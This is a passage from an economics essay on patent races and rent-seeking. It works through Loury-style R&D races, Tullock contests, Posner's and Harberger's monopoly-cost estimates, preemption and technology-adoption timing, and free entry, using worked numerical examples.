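But the joint optimum is different in a Tullock contest, where the rivals would do best as a group to spend nothing, because one of them gets the prize anyway. In research, nobody gets the prize unless somebody spends, and the group gains from having it early. This gain shrinks as the discount rate falls. At a rate of 1 percent, a common owner of the two labs would spend only $0.10 million in total and wait 2.2 years on average, while racers would still spend about $1.25 million each. A Tullock contest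 predicts the racers' spending well, but not how fast they would want to go if they could agree.

The equivalence also depends on when firms pay. Without discounting, a firm's payoff in Lee and Wilde's race is (V·h − x)/(a + h), so a faster rival reduces the firm's expected costs as well as its chance of winning. In a Tullock contest, a rival's effort reduces the firm's chance of winning but not its costs.

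### Too fast for the firms, too slow for the public

Economists have long suspected that private firms do too little research, because an inventor collects only part of what an invention is worth. Customers would often have paid more than the price, and other firms learn from the discovery without paying for it. Even so, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, showed that competition to be first can push the pace of research beyond the social optimum. It may also leave firms taking too few risks.

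Suppose one lab finds the $10 million drug a week before its rival would have. The winner collects the whole $10 million. If the drug is worth $30 million to society, including the winner, getting it a week earlier is worth about $58,000 at 10 percent a year. The private reward for being first is then more than 170 times what being first contributes. An inventor can therefore collect only a small part of a drug's value and still receive far more than society gains from having the drug sooner.

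Reinganum's survey describes a model by Dasgupta and Stiglitz in which spending alone determines the date of discovery. It likens the model to a *first-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In the worked example, suppose each lab made its discovery after exactly its average waiting time. The labs would outbid each other until the winning research plan cost $9.7 million, nearly the whole prize, and delivered the drug in about four months. When the discovery date is random, the two labs spend a quarter of the prize, because a lab that is outspent may still discover the drug first.

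The two labs in the worked race therefore go too fast for their own good, but that does not settle whether they go too fast for society. Let W be the drug's value to everyone on the day of discovery, of which the winner's V is a part. A planner who cared about everyone would use the common owner's condition with W in place of V. Comparing this with the racers' condition shows that the race runs at the socially best speed when W·r = V·(a + r), or

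W / V = 1 + a/r.

If the drug is worth more than this multiple of the patent, the race is too slow for society. In the worked race a is 1.117 and r is 0.1, so the drug would have to be worth about twelve times as much to society as to the winner. The multiple is high because the labs already expect a discovery within months, which leaves a planner little delay to remove.

The answer changes when research is slower. If the problem is about 110 times as costly, each of the two racing labs reaches a rate of only 0.1 a year, and the multiple falls to two. If the drug is worth $30 million in all and the patent is still worth $10 million, the average waiting times are as follows.

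| Who chooses the speed | Average wait for the drug |
|---|---|
| The two labs acting as one owner | 6.8 years |
| The two labs racing | 5.0 years |
| A planner who counts everyone | 4.2 years |

The labs spend more than would maximize their joint profit but less than would be best for society. An agreement to slow down would raise their joint profit but delay the drug by almost two more years. In Loury's model, the only cost of faster research is money. If it also endangered bystanders, the planner would choose a longer wait.

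Evidence on the value of W is thin. Doraszelski cites a 1977 study of 17 industrial innovations by Mansfield and colleagues, which estimated a median yearly return of 56 percent for society and 25 percent for the firms. These are returns on money invested, so they do not give W/V directly, and 17 successful cases are weak evidence about failed projects. They do suggest that the public often gains a good deal that firms do not. But Doraszelski also notes that some firms surround a core invention with a fence of further patents. A fence can block both substitutes and improvements, so a patent may be worth more to its owner than to society.

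### When the loser gets something too

All the results so far are for races in which the loser gets nothing, and Doraszelski shows how much they depend on this assumption. His model has two identical firms that pay until one succeeds, as in Lee and Wilde. If we read his units as billions of dollars, the winner in one of his examples gets $230 million and the loser gets nothing. The firms discover the product after three years on average, compared with about 5.9 years if they had a single owner. Racing lowers their combined value from $146 million to $128 million.

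In Doraszelski's other example, the loser can copy the product immediately and for free, so both firms get $230 million whoever succeeds. Each firm now hopes the other will do the work. They take 6.9 years on average, whereas a single owner would take 3.9, and their combined value falls from $333 million to $316 million. The firms again lose money by failing to coordinate, this time because they are too slow.

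Under Doraszelski's general condition, both firms do too much research if the loser gets less than its place in the race was worth just before the rival succeeded, because each firm's research then harms the other. If the loser gets more than that, each firm's research helps the other and both do too little. In the first example, a firm's place is worth $64 million and the loser gets nothing, so the harm is large. Splitting the same total into about $158 million for the winner and about $73 million for the loser would bring both firms exactly to their joint optimum, because losing would then leave a firm no worse off than it was during the race.

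Mina and Joe's taxi company used the same remedy when it split the fare. The remedy serves the rivals' joint interest, so it helps the public only if the race was also too fast for the public. Doraszelski also shows that, whatever the discovery is worth to society, a planner can set payments for the winner and the loser that produce the socially best effort without giving away the discovery's full value. The planner would have to know how valuable the discovery is and how hard it will be to make, which is seldom possible beforehand.

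Surveys of manufacturers, including one by Cohen and colleagues in 2000, indicate that patents are far from perfect protection for inventions. Most real races probably lie between Doraszelski's two examples, so the winner-take-all assumption behind Loury's result overstates the tendency to rush in many industries. The size of this overstatement is hard to measure. Belleflamme notes that there is little empirical work on patent races and suggests that this is because races are hard to recognise. Firms file patents for many reasons besides beating a rival, and a list of patents does not show who else was trying for the same one.

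## Rent-seeking as a social cost of monopoly

The laboratories in Loury's patent race waste money, but they also make the discovery sooner. Tullock's lobbyists spend money competing for a tariff or an exclusive licence, and the public may get nothing in return. To measure that loss, economists had to decide which part of a monopoly's gain is a cost to society and which part is only a transfer.

Suppose a town gives one company the sole right to run a ferry for a season. At a price of P dollars, passengers buy 100 − P tickets, and carrying each passenger costs the company $20. If several ferries competed, the price would fall to $20 and 80 people would cross. A sole operator maximises its profit, (P − 20)(100 − P), by charging $60. It then sells 40 tickets and makes $40 on each, for a total of $1,600.

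The passengers lose $2,400. The 40 who still cross each pay $40 more than before, and the company collects all of that $1,600. The other 40 stay at home. They were willing to pay between just over $20 and almost $60 for a crossing that costs $20 to provide, so they lose $20 each on average, or $800 in total, which nobody gains. On a graph of the demand for tickets, the $1,600 forms a rectangle and the $800 a triangle, so economists call the two amounts the rectangle and the triangle.

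Harberger counted only the triangle, which is very small when prices are only a little too high. If the ferry charged $22 instead of $60, the rectangle would be $156 and the triangle $2. Posner derived a rule of thumb for such cases. The ratio of the triangle to the rectangle is about half the percentage price increase times the *price elasticity*, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. Harberger had estimated a price increase of about 6 percent and assumed an elasticity of 1, so his triangle was about 3 percent of the rectangle. Counting the whole rectangle as a cost too would raise his figure from 0.1 percent of gross national product (GNP) to 3.4 percent.

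### How a transfer becomes a cost

Tullock compares monopoly with theft to argue that monopoly profit, the rectangle in the standard diagram, should be counted as a social cost. Stealing a radio only transfers it to the thief, but thieves spend time stealing and owners buy locks. Similarly, a company may spend money to win a monopoly ferry licence, using labour and materials that could have produced something else.

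In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003), Tullock recalls how the idea arose. Other economists had found Harberger's numbers hard to believe, and Harvey Leibenstein had proposed in 1966 that firms sheltered from competition become slack and let their costs rise. Tullock doubted that owners would pass up profits they could keep. He imagined a firm that can drive out its competitors for $99 and then earn a monopoly profit of $100. Proper accounts would record a profit of $1, so a statistician looking for monopoly in them would find almost none. Three journals rejected his original article before the *Western Economic Journal* printed it, two on the grounds that it was wrong and one because its editor thought the ideas were already well known.

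Posner turned the argument into a rule that firms competing for a monopoly will together spend as much as it is worth. If ten firms have an equal chance of a monopoly worth $1 million, each will spend $100,000. For the ferry, ten companies would spend $160 each, which uses up the $1,600 profit rectangle and raises the monopoly's cost to society from $800 to $2,400. Posner thought this also explained why nobody had noticed the spending. Nine tenths of it goes into failed lobbying campaigns and rejected applications, while the winner shows a cost of $100,000 and a profit of $900,000.

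As in any Tullock contest, the companies would jointly do best by spending nothing and drawing lots for the licence, but society would still bear the deadweight loss (the triangle). Society would do best with no exclusive licence, which would leave the companies with no profit.

The social cost could exceed even $2,400, because passengers can also spend money to block the licence. Tullock counted such efforts, as he had counted the householder's locks. The passengers would lose $2,400 from the licence, more than the operator would gain, so in principle they could outspend every applicant. But each has at most $40 at stake and would have to find and organise the others. Tullock and James Buchanan gave several reasons in 1968 why consumers tend to lose this fight once a monopoly exists.

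### When the whole rectangle disappears

Besides constant costs and competition that drives expected profit to zero, Posner's result requires that firms be risk-neutral and that their spending have no useful by-products. Franklin Fisher argued in a 1985 reply to Posner that conditions of this kind are too special for the profit rectangle to serve as a general measure of the loss.

Anyone can apply for a patent or a television licence, as Posner pointed out in defending the competition between firms, but not everyone applies on equal terms. William Rogerson's game-theoretic reply (1979), which has the same main title as Posner's paper, showed that part of the rent survives if some firms have lower costs of organising than others, or if the government reassigns a monopoly every year and the current holder has an advantage at the hearings. Suppose two companies compete for the ferry licence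 under Tullock's rule with m = 1. If they are equal, each spends $400, which uses up half the rent. If the council counts each dollar spent by last year's operator as two, each company spends $356. The operator then wins two times in three and has an expected net gain of $711, compared with $178 for the challenger.

This saving may be smaller than it appears. If holding the licence this year brings an advantage next year, the first award is worth more than one year's profit, and companies will compete harder for it. How much of the rent is left then depends on how equal the companies were at the start.

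A similar problem arises with costs. Suppose only one lawyer in town understands the council's procedures. She would earn $300 elsewhere, but the applicants bid her fee up to $1,000. The town loses the $300 worth of other legal work she would have done, and the remaining $700 is a transfer to her. Posner accepted this and called such income a rent to the suppliers of specialised resources, but he saw little reason to think that obtaining monopolies generally requires resources in fixed supply. His view seems doubtful for well-connected lobbyists, since few people can have close access to the same minister. But a $700 premium also gives other people a reason to spend years acquiring the same connections, and the time they spend is a social cost.

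Bribes are only transfers, but Posner pointed out that people will spend real resources to get an official post that brings in bribes. There is a further cost if officials can create the restrictions they are paid to lift. *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption* (2018) attributes to Tullock the insight that political insiders can manipulate rules more cheaply than outsiders, and so can collect money by threatening to tighten permissions or offering to loosen them. If an official invents the exclusive ferry licence in order to sell it for $1,600, the $1,600 is a pure transfer, but the $800 deadweight-loss triangle exists only because of the sale.

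Posner favoured auctioning television licences, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, awarded after hearings in which each applicant tried to prove that it would best serve the public interest. An auction would replace the cost of the hearings with a payment to the government. Posner noted that applicants would have a reason to spend money on rigging the auction, and wanted penalties to deter this.

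Risk aversion matters less, but it works in the same direction. A company that dislikes risk might pay only $120 for a one-in-ten chance of $1,600. Ten such companies would spend $1,200 in total and leave a quarter of the rent intact.

The last condition, that the spending is useless, fails in Posner's own main example. American regulators kept air fares well above the competitive level, and the airlines, which could not compete on price, competed on service until their costs had risen to meet the fares. Passengers got some benefit from the better service. Suppose the town fixes the ferry fare at $60 but lets anyone operate, and the companies spend the extra $40 per ticket on comforts that passengers value at $15. Demand rises, 55 people cross, and passengers lose about $1,690 in total compared with a $20 fare and no comforts. They would lose $710 more if the $40 bought nothing, but the loss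 is still large because the comforts cost much more than passengers would choose to pay for them.

Low spending on rent-seeking also does not prove that an arrangement is good. Posner observed that trade unions limited the resources spent on gaining admission by basing membership on things an applicant could not buy, such as being white or being a member's son. Such a rule can reduce rent dissipation to almost nothing.

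### Why lobbyists seem to spend so little

A firm that hopes to gain $1 billion from a law may need to spend only $10 million on politicians. Economists call this gap the *Tullock paradox*, because a model with full dissipation predicts spending close to $1 billion. According to Henderson, who edits Econlib's encyclopedia, Tullock came to think rent-seeking spending in democracies is probably not very large.

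There are several explanations for the low spending, and more than one may be true. Voters punish politicians who live too well, so a politician cannot ask for much. Politicians who can deliver the same favour undercut one another. No court will enforce a secret bargain, so the buyer pays less. A tariff benefits every firm in an industry, so each is tempted to leave the lobbying to the others. Spending would also be low if money did little to sway the decision. Under Tullock's formula, two equal rivals together spend only 1 percent of the prize if m is 0.02.

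Campaign contributions and lobbying fees, though, are only the easily counted part of rent-seeking spending. A factory that an Indian firm built to qualify for import licences looks like any other investment in the statistics. The paradox is therefore strong evidence against full dissipation through payments to politicians, but weaker evidence about dissipation that does not pass through politics.

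### What the measurements measure

Krueger's 1974 paper contains the first large estimates. She put the rents from government controls in India in 1964 at 7.3 percent of national income, mostly from import licences. In Turkey in 1968, import licences alone produced rents of about 15 percent of GNP. These figures measure the rents available. Krueger argued that people competed fiercely for them but, as Henderson points out, she did not try to estimate what share of the rents was used up in the competition.

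Posner had to assume that share as well. He refused to rely on Harberger's data because Harberger had inferred price increases from profit rates, and in Posner's theory the cost of winning a monopoly uses up the extra profit. He collected studies of prices instead. The average estimate for airlines was that regulation had raised fares by 66 percent. Together with similar figures for doctors, spectacles, milk, road haulage and oil, this implied a cost of about 20 percent of a regulated industry's revenue. Posner assumed that half of the regulated sector's output came from markets like these and arrived at a cost of 1.7 percent of GNP. For manufacturing and mining, he assumed prices 2 percent above the competitive level, which gave 0.6 percent. He called the estimates crude, and the result that regulation costs more than private monopoly depends heavily on his guess of 2 percent.

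Cowling and Mueller (1978), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly Power*, disputed both that ranking and Harberger's small triangle. A firm that maximises its profit and charges only 6 percent above cost must expect to lose most of its customers if it charges more. Its implied elasticity is about 18, whereas Harberger assumed 1. If cost and demand are straight lines, the triangle is half of the monopoly profit however small the markup, as it is for the ferry. Cowling and Mueller also measured each firm's profit against a competitive return on capital, while Harberger compared industries with the average, which already contains monopoly profit. They used data on individual firms, so one company's losses could not cancel another's gains.

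They applied this to 734 American firms in 1963–66 and about 100 British ones in 1968–69. The table shows the estimated costs as a percentage of corporate sector output.

| What the estimate counts | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| The triangle | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| The triangle, if advertising is really monopoly profit spent on keeping the monopoly | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| The same, plus all advertising as waste | 12.3 | 5.4 |
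| The same, plus monopoly profit after tax, as a stand-in for rivals' rent-seeking | 13.1 | 7.2 |

Under Harberger's assumptions about demand, estimates for the same firms ranged from 0.4 to 7 percent in the United States and from 0.2 to 3 percent in Britain.

The rent-seeking that Tullock and Posner described enters mainly in the last row, and it adds less than one percentage point in the United States, far less than advertising does. The telephone company AT&T had the second-largest social cost of any American firm, over $1 billion a year, although its profit was below the competitive return. All of that cost came from its advertising. Cowling and Mueller conceded that treating all advertising as waste is extreme. They also warned against reading the total as the gain from abolishing all monopoly at once, because how readily customers leave a firm depends partly on being able to compare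 its rivals' prices.

Stephen Littlechild criticized the estimates in 1981 in the journal that had published them. His main objection was that high profits in a given year need not come from monopoly, since some come from luck and some are the reward for a new product that would otherwise not exist. This is a serious problem for the American figures because Cowling and Mueller set the losses of unprofitable firms to zero. Even if profits were due to chance, without any monopoly, their method would still give a positive social cost, because it would count the gains of lucky firms and ignore the losses of unlucky ones. Averaging profits over four years reduces this error but does not remove it.

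None of these studies observes what rent-seekers spend, which is easier to do when the rules of the competition are on record. In the 1980s, the FCC gave away many licences for mobile telephone networks by lottery and received nearly 400,000 applications. Thomas Hazlett and Robert Michaels studied this case in 1993 to estimate the cost of rent-seeking. Such a lottery is close to Posner's model. If a licence is worth $1 million and an application costs $500, it pays to apply until there are 2,000 applicants, who together spend $1 million. Applicants don't need any skill in running a telephone network, provided the winner can sell the licence.

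In a more recent case, share traders race to react to news. When news changes the value of a share, the first trader to reach the exchange can buy or sell at the old price. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) studied these races using London Stock Exchange records that include failed attempts, which let them identify losers as well as winners. They found about one race per minute in the shares of each of the largest British companies. Races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about a fifth of trading volume. The average race was worth very little, but the prizes across the world's stock markets came to about $5 billion a year.

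That is again the size of the prize. Trading firms could be spending less than this on faster equipment, especially as six firms accounted for over 80 percent of the wins and losses. If those six were equal and m were 1, their spending would be five sixths of the prize under Tullock's formula.

### Research between waste and use

Trading races are close to pure waste, because nobody outside the race benefits much from having a share price corrected a few millionths of a second sooner. Research races are harder to classify. Suppose a new drug has the same demand curve as the ferry, and nobody would have discovered it without the prospect of a monopoly. The company earns $1,600, and patients gain $800 over what they pay. Before the cost of research, society is $2,400 better off than it would be without the drug, even though the price is three times the unit cost. If competing companies spent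 the entire $1,600 on research, patients would still gain $800. The profit rectangle is a cost of monopoly only when the product would have existed anyway.

Posner recognized that where research would otherwise be too scarce, a monopoly attracts resources to it that do some good, and he called this the economic justification of the patent system. But a single budget can pay for both discovery and keeping out competitors. Boldrin and Levine (2003), in *Rent-Seeking and Innovation*, distinguish introducing a new product, which they regard as valuable, from spending to remain its only supplier, which they say never has positive social value. The second category includes guarding trade secrets as well as lobbying for longer patents. In a survey they cite, 51 percent of research laboratory managers considered secrecy an effective way to profit from an invention, compared with 35 percent for product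 patents and 23 percent for process patents.

Boldrin and Levine dispute the common defence that patents persuade inventors to publish their secrets. If a patent lasts 20 years, an inventor who can keep a secret for 30 years will keep it, and one who could keep it for only eight will take the patent. Compared with having no patents, the public waits just as long for the first invention and 12 years longer for free use of the second. The argument takes both inventions as given, so it leaves out any research that the patent encouraged. It also leaves out what other inventors can learn from a published patent before it expires.

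Boldrin and Levine also found that patents can make an inventor spend more on secrecy. Posner, by contrast, had compared patents with laws against theft, which reduce the need for locks. In Boldrin and Levine's model, an inventor builds up production gradually and can buy legal protection later, which is worth its price only once output is large. Until then, the inventor must keep the invention secret, and the secret is worth more because it can later be turned into a legal monopoly. The inventor is certain to spend more on secrecy than without patents when protection is so expensive that it is barely worth buying.

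Their example of the problem is less convincing than their model. They describe hybrid seed as a technique developed at great expense because its makers could control it, with little advantage in yield over ordinary seed. But hybrid maize spread quickly among American farmers, even though they had to buy new seed every year and could have gone back to saving their own. Zvi Griliches estimated in 1958 that the research had repaid its cost to society many times over. Developing hybrid seed was probably both productive investment and rent-seeking, since the seed raised yields and also locked out competitors. The same is true of much of AI companies' spending on data centres, which they use to serve customers as well as to compete in the race.

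### Harm that costs the rivals nothing

The estimates so far include only money, or labour and materials that money could buy. Suppose the town will give the ferry licence to the first company with a boat ready, and two companies compete. If each spends $400 on overtime, society loses $800 in overtime and $800 in the deadweight-loss triangle, for a total of $1,600. Now suppose a company can save the same amount of time, at no cost to itself, by skipping the hull inspection. Passengers cannot tell whether a boat has been inspected, and an uninspected boat causes them an expected $2,000 of harm over the season.

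If both companies skip the inspection, their chances are still even and neither spends anything, so rent dissipation falls from half of the prize to zero. But the real cost to society is $2,800, more than the $2,400 it would lose if the rivals spent the entire rent competing for it. An economist who counted only the companies' spending and the lost trade would put the cost at $800 and wrongly conclude that the rivalry had become less wasteful.

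Rivals who calculate correctly will not, on average, spend more than the prize is worth, because they are spending their own money, but the harm they do to other people can exceed that amount. In Posner's paper, a thief takes three radios and drops one on the way out, and the broken radio corresponds to the deadweight-loss triangle. If the thief also ran over a pedestrian while driving away, that harm would be counted neither in the value of the radios nor in the hours spent stealing them.

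## Leaders, laggards and the rush to move first

In Loury's model, past work brings a firm no nearer to a discovery, so nobody is ever ahead and a firm would learn nothing useful by watching its rival. In most real projects, progress accumulates. A company that has finished its first drug trial is nearer to a patent than one still hiring chemists, and each can often see roughly how far the other has got. The one behind may then give up.

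### When a small lead ends the race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) works out when a follower should quit. In its simplest model, a firm's hazard rate of discovery rises with the time it has spent on research, no firm can work faster than another, and a firm that stops cannot come back.

Suppose a lab pays $2 million a year for research on a drug. It spends two years on preparation, with no chance of success, and then finds the drug at a rate of 0.5 a year. The patent is worth $10 million and the discount rate is 10 percent. A lab working alone can expect a profit of $0.47 million. If two labs start together and neither quits, each can expect to lose $1.39 million.

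If one lab starts a month before the other, both would still lose money if neither quit. But the leader has less and less preparation left to pay for, and after about eight months it would profit from continuing even if the follower stayed to the end. From then on the follower could not drive the leader out and would still face a loss itself, so it would quit. Because the follower can foresee this, it has no reason to pay for the earlier months either. It quits on the first day, even though it would have won 48 percent of the time had both stayed.

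Fudenberg and his co-authors call this *ε-preemption*, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small amount. The result depends on *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which rules out plans that rely on threats a firm would not carry out. If the follower could commit to continuing whatever happened, the leader might drop out instead.

ε-preemption also requires that the follower can never become the favourite. Fudenberg and his co-authors remove this condition by splitting the research into two stages, a preliminary invention and then a patentable design. Suppose each stage costs $2 million a year and succeeds at a rate of 0.5, with the same prize and discount rate as before. Two labs that both went on to the end would each lose $0.28 million on average, yet both start. When one makes the preliminary invention, the other would lose money by continuing, so it quits and leaves the winner with a project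 worth $5 million. Racing for that project is worth $0.45 million to each lab at the outset.

If experience also raises the chance of making the preliminary invention, a lab that starts late may still join because it could take the lead by luck. Depending on the costs, it quits at once, keeps trying until a certain date, or stays until its rival makes the preliminary invention early enough to leave it no realistic chance of winning.

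A follower can also catch up before the leader sees its progress. Suppose labs see each other's progress only at the end of each quarter. In a quarter, a lab can work slowly and complete one unit of work for $0.8 million, or work fast and complete two for $2 million. The leader needs one more unit to win a $10 million patent, and the follower needs two. If both finish in the same quarter, the lab that has done more work in total wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. If the leader were sure to work slowly, the follower would pay $2 million for an even chance at the patent. If the leader were sure to work fast, the follower would quit, and the leader could have won by working slowly. In equilibrium, the leader works fast 60 percent of the time and the follower quits 76 percent of the time.

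A follower two units behind always quits. When labs see each other's progress sooner, a smaller gap is enough to make the follower quit, and if they see it immediately, any lead is enough. Better information about rivals can therefore end a race instead of intensifying it. Firms may prefer to hide their progress altogether. *Preemption Games with Private Information* models that case and finds that stronger patent rights do not necessarily lead firms to disclose more.

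### A race in steps

The textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* contains a race small enough to solve by hand, simplified from the model in Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985). Two firms take turns. On its turn a firm can stand still, take one step for $1 million or take two steps for $4 million. The first to reach the finish wins a $6.5 million prize. A firm without a rival would take one step at a time.

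We can solve the race by working backwards from the finish. If both firms are two steps away, the firm whose turn it is takes both steps at once, because otherwise its rival would. If one firm is two steps away and the other three, the nearer one wins whoever moves first. The other stays where it is, because the nearer firm would respond to any move by finishing immediately. The table shows what happens when the two start level. The firm with the second turn spends nothing in any of these races.

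| Steps each has left | What the firm with the first turn does | Its total cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One step | 1 |
| 2 | Two steps at once | 4 |
| 3 | One step at a time | 3 |
| 4 | Two steps at once, then one at a time | 6 |
| 5 | One step at a time | 5 |
| 6 | One step at a time | 6 |

With more than six steps to go, neither firm starts. The rival raises the winner's costs only when two or four steps remain, and then only on the first turn. Harris and Vickers found the same pattern in their fuller model, where the winner often behaves exactly as if it were alone. They concluded that a monopolist may have little to fear from a potential competitor in a patent race.

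The leader can go slowly only because it could speed up if challenged. At three steps each, it spends $3 million. If it could never borrow more than that, it could not pay to speed up, and that threat is what keeps its rival from moving.

The outcome also depends on how much the prize is worth to each firm. Suppose both are four steps away but the prize is worth only $4.5 million to one of them. That firm would have to spend $6 million to win, so it gives up even if it has the first turn. The other firm can then finish for $4 million instead of $6 million.

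### Why effort peaks when rivals are level

One firm never advances in this race because nothing is uncertain. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, added luck, so that spending raises the chance of completing the next stage but doesn't guarantee it. They found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and both try harder as the gap narrows.

In his doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), Vickers described a tug-of-war in which the prize goes to the first player to get a certain number of stages ahead. In a small example, the required lead is three stages and the prize is $10 million. A lab that completes stages at a rate of h a year pays h² million dollars a year, and there is no discounting.

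| Gap between the labs | Leader spends ($m a year) | Follower spends ($m a year) | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.53 | 2.53 | 50% |
| One stage | 2.53 | 0.63 | 81% |
| Two stages | 0.63 | 0.04 | 96% |

When the leader is one stage ahead, gaining another stage is worth $3.2 million to it, because that nearly ends the contest. Catching up is worth only $1.6 million to the follower, because it returns the labs to the most expensive part of the contest. The leader doesn't ease off until it is two stages ahead. From a level start, the labs spend 59 percent of the prize on average, most of it while they are level or one stage apart.

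*Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a later paper on contests with random progress, names ε-preemption and *increasing dominance* as two main outcomes in the patent-race literature. Under increasing dominance, the follower tends to fall further behind, as it does here. In all these models a follower can only change how much it spends, so it cannot catch up by taking less care.

### When being first is the prize

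Rivals can also use up a prize by claiming it too early, as Yoram Barzel pointed out in 1968. Suppose the first firm to install a new technology gets a market worth $10 million on the day of installation. Installing it costs $20 million today, and the cost falls at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year, which is also the discount rate. A firm with the sole right to install it would wait almost 14 years, until the cost was $5 million, and that right is worth $1.25 million today.

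If any firm may install the technology, each wants to do so slightly before the others as long as some profit is left. The first installation then comes after 6.9 years, when the cost has fallen to $10 million and the profit is zero. This is seven years too early for the firms jointly, but it is the best date for society if the technology is worth $20 million to everyone together.

In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) let the slower firm adopt the technology too. Suppose two newspapers each earn $3 million a year. If only one has a new press, it earns $6 million and its rival earns $2 million. If both have one, each earns $3.5 million. A press costs $60 million now, and the price falls at 10 percent a year. The last two columns of the table give each paper's discounted profits, net of the press's cost.

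| | First press (years from now) | Second press (years from now) | First paper ($m) | Second paper ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both commit to dates in advance | 13.9 | 20.8 | 30.6 | 28.4 |
| Neither can commit | 6.1 | 20.8 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Neither ever buys | – | – | 30.0 | 30.0 |

In 1981, Reinganum solved the case in which firms commit to their adoption dates in advance. Without commitment, if one newspaper plans to buy the press in year 13.9, its rival gains by buying slightly earlier. The same reasoning keeps moving the date earlier until buying first is no better than buying second. At that date the press costs $32.5 million, and both newspapers are worse off than if it had never been invented.

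Firms sometimes do better by adopting a new technology second. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) surveys models in which the first buyer finds out whether a technology works and others learn from its experience. In Hoppe's own model, two firms rush to adopt when success is likely and wait for each other when it is doubtful. A slight fall in the chance of success can leave both firms better off by ending the rush.

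### An incumbent against a challenger

The firm with the most to gain from a patent may be the one that already has the market. Suppose the ferry operator earns $1,600 a season, and a rival could compete with it by holding the patent on a new type of boat that is no cheaper to run. In a standard model of two competitors, each would earn $711. The rival would therefore pay up to $711 for the patent, while the operator would pay up to $889, the amount it would lose by sharing the market. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modeled such a race as an auction in 1982. In such an auction, the operator would outbid the rival, pay $711 and keep its monopoly, and it might never use the new boat.

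In their auction only the winner pays, whereas research budgets are lost whoever wins. Vickers shows that if both pay, the order of bids matters. An incumbent that bids first has to spend $711 to keep the challenger out, but if the challenger bids first, it bids nothing and the incumbent gets the patent for almost nothing. The number of patents matters too. If either of two patents would let the challenger in, the incumbent would have to pay $1,422 to block both, which is more than the $889 it would save.

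Reinganum reached the opposite conclusion in 1983 with a race in which the date of discovery is uncertain. In the earlier example, two labs pay for research by the year, the prize is $10 million, and each lab spends $0.71 million a year. If one of them already earns $0.5 million a year from an older drug, and the new drug will wipe out that income whoever discovers it, the incumbent spends $0.52 million a year and the challenger $0.68 million. The challenger then wins 53 percent of the time.

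When discovery is uncertain, the incumbent holds back because its own success would end its existing profit, and by slowing down it can expect to keep that profit for longer. In the auction it has no such reason to hold back, since the challenger would bring out the product at almost the same time if the incumbent did not.

But uncertainty alone does not reverse Gilbert and Newbery's result. In the drug example, the new product replaces the old one completely, so winning brings both labs the same market. If the innovation were minor, the incumbent would also be defending its monopoly against a competitor, and that motive could outweigh the other. Gilbert and Newbery replied to Reinganum that the disagreement came from the order of moves, not from uncertainty. Vickers thought no assumption about the order was entirely satisfactory in models where firms choose their budgets only once.

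### Whether people and firms race

Daniel Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) tested the 1987 model of Harris and Vickers in a laboratory experiment where participants invested in a patent race with several stages. Participants who were tied invested more near the end, as the theory predicts, but investment rose with progress in general, so this may have had little to do with rivalry. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and followers did not drop out as the gap widened.

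A later experiment came closer to the theory. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, randomly paired anonymous participants and varied who started ahead and how far both were from the goal. Effort was highest when the two were level, lower for leaders and lowest for followers. Players also invested more after benefiting from their rival's research in the previous round, an effect the simpler models leave out. Overall, the experiments give more support to the claim that rivals try hardest when they are level than to the claim that a small lead ends the race.

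Josh Lerner (1997) followed makers of computer disk drives from 1971 to 1988, when they competed to store more data in the same space. Firms behind the leader were the most likely to bring out a better drive. This is evidence of racing, but not of the kind in which the follower gives up. Followers may have kept going because a firm that lost one round could try again in the next. In a model of such repeated races in Vickers's thesis, one firm becomes dominant if competition to sell the product is intense, but the lead can pass between firms if it is milder. Lerner observed new products but not research budgets, so followers may have launched more often without spending more.

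Some evidence from newspapers suggests that firms adopt a technology sooner when they fear a rival will do so first. Hoppe reports a study by David Genesove (1999) of American dailies that could switch to offset presses in the 1960s. Where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt the new press, which fits this idea. But a town that has lost a newspaper may also be a poor place to invest in one. It is less clear whether firms gain from being first. In the 1990s, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied 50 markets and found that almost half of the pioneers had failed. Earlier studies had left out failed pioneers, which made moving first look safer than it was.

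Drug research seems the most natural place to look for patent races. Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson (1994) obtained internal records of individual research programmes from ten large pharmaceutical companies. If the companies had been racing, each one's spending in a field should have responded to its rivals' spending there, but the link was weak. A company's spending depended mainly on its own expertise and past programmes and on the scientific opportunities in the field. Companies also tended to make more discoveries when their rivals did, which suggests that firms learned from one another. However, the records cover whole fields of research, so a race between two laboratories for the same compound might not show up in them.

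## What entry, mergers and joint research do to a race

The models described so far fix the number of rivals in advance. In most industries, companies can join a race if they expect to profit, and those already in it can merge or do their research together.

*Free entry* means that firms keep joining until one more would expect a loss. Suppose several laboratories can try for the $10 million patent in Loury's race, and each must first spend $0.5 million on equipment. Ten labs will join, each expecting a profit of about $41,000. An eleventh would leave every lab with an expected loss of about $12,000. Together the ten spend $5 million on equipment and $4.4 million on research, which uses up nearly all of the prize. A single owner of all the labs would open only one and expect to keep $7.8 million. If the drug is worth $30 million to society, a planner would open two labs, and ten racing labs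 leave society $5.9 million worse off than those two would.

Loury treated the excess of firms as a second inefficiency, separate from each firm's overspending. A newcomer counts its whole expected prize as a gain, although most of it comes out of the other labs' expected prizes. Limiting each lab's spending does not solve this, because it makes joining the race more profitable. If every lab that joined kept to the speed best for the group, eighteen labs would join instead of ten. Together they would again use up almost the whole prize, this time mainly on equipment.

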